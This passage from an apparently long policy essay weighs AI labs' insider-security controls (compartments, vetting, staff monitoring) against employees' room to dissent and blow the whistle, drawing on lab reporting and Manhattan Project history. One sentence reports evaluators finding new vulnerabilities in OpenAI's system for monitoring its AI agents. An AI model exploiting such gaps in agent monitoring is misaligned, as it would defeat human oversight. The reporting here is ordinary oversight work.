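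The monitoring may also wrongly flag people whose job is to combine ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count a pattern of requests to several compartments as a possible sign of a spy, but a researcher trying to fit several teams' methods together would produce much the same pattern.

### How many people would live under these rules?

Aschenbrenner's list is close to ISL5, but he applies parts of it more widely. In Situational Awareness, he calls for all research staff to work in a SCIF, the type of secure room that the US government uses for secret intelligence. He also wants security clearances, regular integrity testing, constant monitoring, rigid compartments, and approval from more than one person before anyone runs code. He wants the government to provide the threat of prison, which partly exists already because employees can go to prison for stealing trade secrets.

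He writes of "substantially reduced freedoms to leave" without explaining whether he means leaving the job, the site or the country. He may well mean the job, because elsewhere he worries that a Chinese lab could offer $100 million to someone who knows all the secrets. Quantitative trading firms, which he holds up as a model of secrecy, often pay departing staff not to work for competitors for months. Labs in San Francisco would struggle to copy that, because almost all noncompete agreements are unenforceable in California. RAND's lists restrict travel and moves between compartments but not resignation.

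Aschenbrenner thinks these measures need not turn a whole company into a military base, because only dozens of people at a lab need to know the key details of any one breakthrough, even if more know the basic idea. The lab could vet and monitor those people intensively. RAND's SL3 limits on access to weights are on a similar scale. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights with a cap on the output, up to 50 may have direct access on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies.

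But Aschenbrenner's estimate is for one secret, and a leading lab has many. Twenty secrets with 40 people each could involve as many as 800 employees. Overlap between the groups would normally reduce that total, but ISL5 largely forbids overlap among the most sensitive compartments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also note that many techniques are useful only if a lab shares them widely with the engineers who apply them. The most intrusive vetting might still be confined to a minority, but Aschenbrenner wants every researcher to work in a secure room.

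### What labs had adopted by late 2026

OpenAI's tighter rules became public in July 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* reports that the company had introduced biometric access controls and "information tenting", which lets employees enter only the projects they have clearance for. While OpenAI was developing the o1 model, codenamed Strawberry, staff could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) adds that OpenAI increased its vetting of staff and that the changes accelerated after DeepSeek released R1.

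By November 2026, the tents included physical barriers. OpenAI had walled off parts of its offices and installed turnstiles, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), a summary of Financial Times reporting. Meta had put its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it uses strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. It did not specify whether the monitoring covers only access to files, as at ISL3, or also the content of messages, as at ISL4. In its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic said that people had applied for jobs under false identities and warned that states or competitors could put pressure on staff after they join.

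Compartments don't help much if staff can open files outside their own work. Former employees and others told Reuters that OpenAI kept most of its code in one repository, so anyone with access to the code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, AsiaOne, 2026). OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls and has restricted access further. According to a court filing, Alfozan used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn about such tools, which can show employees material from compartments they aren't cleared for.

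The labs are also hiring more people to investigate their own staff. Anthropic recruited for 33 insider-risk positions in 2026, up from 14 a year earlier, and OpenAI for 22, up from nine, according to data from the employment-data firm Revelio Labs cited in Huxiu's Chinese business article *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026). OpenAI wants its senior investigators to have a US government clearance and at least eight years of experience. They look for evidence in computer logs, access records, public sources and interviews, and they work with human resources, lawyers and sometimes the police. The company's leak investigations can lead to dismissal, and it has fired three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of confidential information, according to *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* (Abdullahi, 2026).

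Huxiu reports that some security officers would go further, recommending checks on employees' finances and social ties, and even lie-detector tests. It also reports that security teams have no veto and that about 90% of companies ignore the risk of a compromised executive. Under RAND's SL4, by contrast, the security team can veto decisions that would weaken protection, and staff are told whom to contact outside the company, such as the FBI, if they suspect a senior official.

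### What the controls cost

No public study measures how much these controls slow a frontier lab, but the rules themselves require some delays. At SL3, staff must wait for a security review before taking sensitive actions involving the weights. At SL4, changes to the code that controls access to the weights are held for about a day so that several people have time to object. RAND notes that popular software for debugging and for interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally, needs full access to the weights and so breaks the SL3 rules. Labs would have to rebuild those tools or move the work to an isolated network.

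Security also takes people away from other work. In August 2026 an OpenAI executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so intense. His opinion fits Aschenbrenner's argument that no lab wants to slow down alone.

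Collaboration at OpenAI suffered when the company introduced tenting. In *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, McKay quotes a person who told the Financial Times, "You either had everything or nothing." OpenAI later refined the policy, which suggests that a lab can fix some of the damage as it learns who needs what information. ISL5, which bans working across compartments, leaves less room for adjustment. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the ban particularly challenging for AI research because researchers often need to combine insights from several areas.

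The burden would be heaviest for staff from other countries. Under ISL5, a foreign national could lose access to the most important work regardless of conduct, and Thiergart has said that many of the industry's technical staff are not US citizens. Naturalized Americans could still qualify for clearance, but ISL4's rules on travel and relationships would affect them more than they would affect colleagues whose families all live nearby. A short item on the industry site Design & Reuse reported that insiders and observers worried OpenAI's 2025 measures might alienate employees of Asian descent or bring scrutiny based on nationality, though this is thin evidence of how staff felt.

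Security advocates can reply that the risk isn't evenly spread either, since a government can more easily threaten an employee whose parents live under its control. This is a good reason to protect such employees and ask whether anyone is pressuring them, but a weaker reason to exclude them, because they take what they know with them. In 1950 the United States revoked the clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist in California whom officials suspected of communist ties. He left for China in 1955 and later led its missile program.

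## Whether these controls leave less room for dissent

Qian lost his clearance because officials doubted his loyalty. An AI researcher who criticizes her company could lose access on similar grounds, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the criticism was the real reason. The controls could also make dissent harder even if no one is punished. Compartments may keep staff from learning about a danger, monitoring may make them wary of discussing it, and secrecy rules may leave them with no evidence to show outsiders.

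Advocates say little about this in their best-known texts. Aschenbrenner's chapter in Situational Awareness does not discuss whistleblowers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection at ISL2, but word it as a way to report "security concerns (including insider abuses)" without fear of reprisal. That wording clearly covers an employee who sees a colleague copying files, but it may not cover one who thinks the company is about to release a dangerous model. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it, so the protection still applies at ISL5, but nothing strengthens it at ISL4, where the lab starts to monitor what employees write to each other.

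### Knowing less

In late 1944 Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, heard from the head of the British team there that Germany had given up on building an atomic bomb. Rotblat had joined the project because he feared a German bomb, so he asked to leave. By his later account, security officers had a file accusing him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviet Union. He showed that parts of it were false, and the authorities let him go on condition that he did not tell his colleagues why.

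Rotblat's objection depended on information that most of his colleagues lacked, but having it might not have led many of them to leave. After Germany surrendered in May 1945, they all knew there would be no German bomb, and the work continued.

Someone at an AI lab may notice a danger only by combining facts from several teams, such as a worrying test result and a release date. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues let each company choose its own compartments, but two of their sample boundaries could keep such facts apart. One separates existing capabilities from future research directions, and the other isolates innovations specific to potentially dangerous capabilities. Staff outside those compartments could know little about the company's plans or its most hazardous work.

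Advocates can answer that critics need to know what a model can do, and that a lab can share this without revealing how it trained the model. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes something similar for a hypothetical government-run project. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever computing power grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed capability. The reports would go to the project's leaders, its internal auditors and a risk-monitoring team. Other researchers might not see them, so the scheme relies on the recipients to object.

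### Expecting to be watched

The US government has run insider-threat programs since 2011. President Obama ordered agencies with classified networks to create them after Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, gave hundreds of thousands of documents to WikiLeaks. His order says the programs must not seek to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower laws protect.

Critics soon complained that agencies were confusing whistleblowers with spies. In 2013 the news service McClatchy reported on a Defense Department document that equated leaking with aiding the country's enemies. In 2014 Senator Charles Grassley told the Senate that his staff had asked the FBI how its program would protect whistleblowers. The program's head had replied that whistleblowers had to register so that the program would know to avoid them. An employee who fears reprisal has good reason not to register.

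These episodes show that some officials had not worked out how to tell the two groups apart, but not how many employees kept quiet as a result. No public study has measured this at an AI lab, though research in other settings offers indirect evidence.

Elizabeth Stoycheff's *Under Surveillance* (2016) tested 255 people's willingness to comment on a Facebook post about American airstrikes, after reminding some of them that the government monitors online activity. Among people who considered such monitoring justified, the reminder made those who thought they held a minority view less willing to express it. If the same holds at work, employees who accept the need for security might censor themselves when they think they are in the minority, but discussing foreign policy with strangers online is very different from dissenting at work.

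Monitoring can also backfire as a security measure. In *Stripped of Agency* (2021), Chase Thiel and colleagues surveyed more than 100 American employees and found more rule-breaking among those whose employers monitored them. They then gave about 200 people a task they could cheat on, and those who were told they were under surveillance cheated more. The researchers concluded that monitored people felt less responsible for their own conduct, and that fair treatment reduced the effect. The experiment supports a causal link between monitoring and petty cheating, but it didn't test anything as serious as selling secrets to a foreign state.

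For *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (2016), Andrew Moore and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University studied three insider incidents and surveyed roughly two dozen organizations with an interest in insider threats. Organizations whose managers gave staff more support reported less insider misconduct. The sample was small, and the causation could run the other way, since a company that catches employees stealing may become less supportive. Still, the result suggests that punishing critics could make a lab less secure.

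Advocates can reply that many employees already assume their employer can read company email, and that a program with written rules may worry them less than unpredictable searches. This reply is weaker at ISL4, where investigators could see critics making contact with each other.

### Losing access or a job

Aschenbrenner's own dismissal from OpenAI shows how hard it can be to separate a security case from a dispute over dissent. He says he wrote an internal memo criticizing the company's security and shared it with the board after a major security incident. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* reports Aschenbrenner's claim that human resources then gave him an official warning and called his worry about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports that company representatives questioned him about his team's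 loyalty before his dismissal.

OpenAI's official reason for firing Aschenbrenner was a leak. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had shared a brainstorming document on future safety and security measures with three outside researchers for feedback, NDTV reported. He says the company found this by going through his computer, Futurism reported. He denies the document contained sensitive information. He also says OpenAI told him the security memo was why it fired him instead of warning him, according to *OpenAI #8*.

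OpenAI denies that Aschenbrenner's concerns led to his dismissal, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). The company also disputes his description of its security and says it had told the board about the incident before he joined, according to CryptoSlate. Woo and Palazzolo, who first reported the dismissal, noted another possible source of tension, which was that Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove chief executive Sam Altman.

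The public record doesn't establish why OpenAI fired him, but it does show that a company can investigate a critic for a leak when outsiders can't judge how serious the leak was. Advocates of tighter security can argue that it would have helped here. ISL3 requires formal sensitivity labels, so both sides might have known in advance whether he could share the document. But the managers being criticized may also be the ones who choose the labels.

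Around the same time, OpenAI was using employment contracts to restrict criticism by former staff. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing employees had to promise in writing never to disparage the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and the company soon dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

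The contracts show that a leading lab had been willing to restrict criticism as well as secrets. They provide little evidence about the effects of vetting or compartments, because they were not a defense against spies. Advocates can fairly point out that the nondisclosure agreements in RAND's lists cover technical insights, which a lab can protect without a non-disparagement clause.

Even with a formal hearing, a person's views on policy may affect a decision about their security clearance. In 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission revoked the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, who had later opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. A review board found him loyal but voted two to one against him, partly because of his conduct over the hydrogen bomb. The commission upheld the result four to one on other grounds, chiefly his associations and lack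 of candor. In 2022 the US energy secretary vacated the decision because the process had been flawed.

The best defense of the commission is that Oppenheimer admitted lying to security officers about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union, so an impartial board might also have ruled against him. The precedent is worrying for a lab because his offense was real. ISL4 has rules about travel, relationships, remote work and social media, and many loyal employees will eventually break one. A manager who wants to remove a critic may be able to do so by punishing her for a violation the company usually overlooks.

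### Having nothing to show outsiders

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* reports that the signers claimed AI companies had retaliated against people who spoke out. The signers asked companies to let staff raise concerns publicly as long as the staff protected trade secrets. They also asked companies not to punish those who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

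The allowance for trade secrets shows that critics of the labs also accept some secrecy. This allowance works if an employee can explain the danger without revealing the secret. If the secret is the evidence, she can only ask people to trust her, and the company can deny her claim without releasing anything.

A recent assessment of Anthropic shows how much evidence these controls can affect. Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's staff worked there for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate.

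METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help its competitors move faster, which is essentially Aschenbrenner's reason for protecting algorithmic insights. The redactions weaken the suggestion that a lab can easily share evidence of danger while guarding its methods, because much of the best evidence here apparently revealed too much about those methods.

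METR could publish its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had removed evidence, and describe which kinds were missing, so the redactions do not show that the company silenced criticism. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wanted fewer redactions, especially in the analysis of possible bottlenecks, but accepted them as necessary to get the assessment at all. He suggested that Congress subpoena the full evidence.

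Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a significant speedup from AI that fell short of doubling the pace of research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a confidential version put the central estimate just below a doubling but called it plausible that the true figure was higher. The public wording matched the central estimate but left out this uncertainty. METR had read both versions and could comment on the difference. An individual employee has no such negotiated right to speak, and one who thought the public version misleading would have needed to disclose confidential text to prove it.

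Officials can also apply secrecy to a protest that gives away no technical information. In July 1945 Szilard, who had earlier campaigned for secrecy, and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition asking President Truman not to use atomic bombs on Japan unless Japan knew the detailed surrender terms and had refused them. They sent it through official channels, but General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, delayed it, and Truman apparently never saw it. In July the army could at least argue that the bomb's existence was secret. It could no longer argue that after Hiroshima, but it still classified the petition and refused to let Szilard publish it.

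### Employees who have spoken out

Many lab employees criticize AI development in public, which is evidence against a general chill on dissent. In July 2026 staff at several labs published *Pacing the Frontier*, a request that the US government support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and more than 1,200 by the next.

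The signers risked little, because much of management agreed with them. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed, and that the letter did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a supportive statement from OpenAI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman also said the industry might have to pace development.

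Another letter is better evidence because its signers publicly opposed a deal that their own employers were apparently considering. Nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen limits on the use of AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* says both companies were reportedly negotiating to take up an arrangement that Anthropic had rejected.

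OpenAI had already introduced information tenting and stricter vetting by then, so such controls do not prevent open disagreement. But signing with 1,000 colleagues is safer than objecting alone, and neither letter depended on secret evidence. The letters also can't show what would happen under ISL4 or ISL5, which no lab is known to have fully adopted.

### Ways to protect both secrets and critics

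A lab could let staff take secrets to an outside recipient who is cleared to hear them. US intelligence employees can bring urgent concerns to an inspector general and, through that office, to the intelligence committees of Congress. Such a route can fail if an official can block a complaint before it reaches the outside recipient. In 2019 the inspector general found a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress for weeks.

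Hastings-Woodhouse wants whoever receives a complaint to be required to resolve it, and proposes that a surrogate represent the employee to keep her anonymous. Compartments make anonymity difficult. Suppose 40 people know about a training method, 40 know about a planned release, and only three know about both. A complaint that mentions both narrows the search to those three, even if a surrogate delivers it.

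A company could also make its security team more independent by having it report to a board committee and requiring approval from someone outside management before it investigates an employee who has recently raised a concern. This would make retaliation harder to disguise, but only if managers cannot control the board. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI warned him for contacting its board.

The lab could also bar investigators from using monitoring data in performance reviews, keep a record of their searches, and exclude messages to regulators, lawyers and the board from monitoring. The flaw in excluding these messages is that software has to identify them first. Employees would be safer with a channel outside the company's systems, though a spy could use it too.

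Embedded evaluators can see evidence that employees are not allowed to take outside the company. Heavy redaction is also avoidable. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, any redacted information important to the conclusions was noted in the text. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents and had found new vulnerabilities.

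The company invites the evaluators and decides what they may publish, which weakens their review. They may also leave the company's secrecy decisions unexamined. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which concerned an earlier Anthropic report, did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out nonpublic evidence. A law could give evaluators access that companies cannot withdraw and let an independent official settle disputes over redactions.

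Whistleblower law already protects some disclosures. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company who have authority over the employee or the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and keep employees who use it informed.

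The protection is narrow. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who comes across a problem by chance may fall outside it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The law does not protect someone who goes to a journalist. California's general whistleblower statute covers more workers, but it does not bar employers from acting against employees who breach trade-secret confidentiality.

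Federal trade-secret law gives immunity to whistleblowers who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It would not protect someone who disclosed a trade secret to report a decision that was reckless but legal.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Grassley introduced in the Senate in May 2025, would close part of that gap. It would protect reports of a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if no law had been broken. It would also protect reports of security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, the kind of warning Aschenbrenner says he gave OpenAI's board. Employees could report to regulators, Congress or people with authority inside the company. The bill would not give them a right to publish the evidence, so its value would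 depend on whether those recipients understood the technical material and were willing to act on it.
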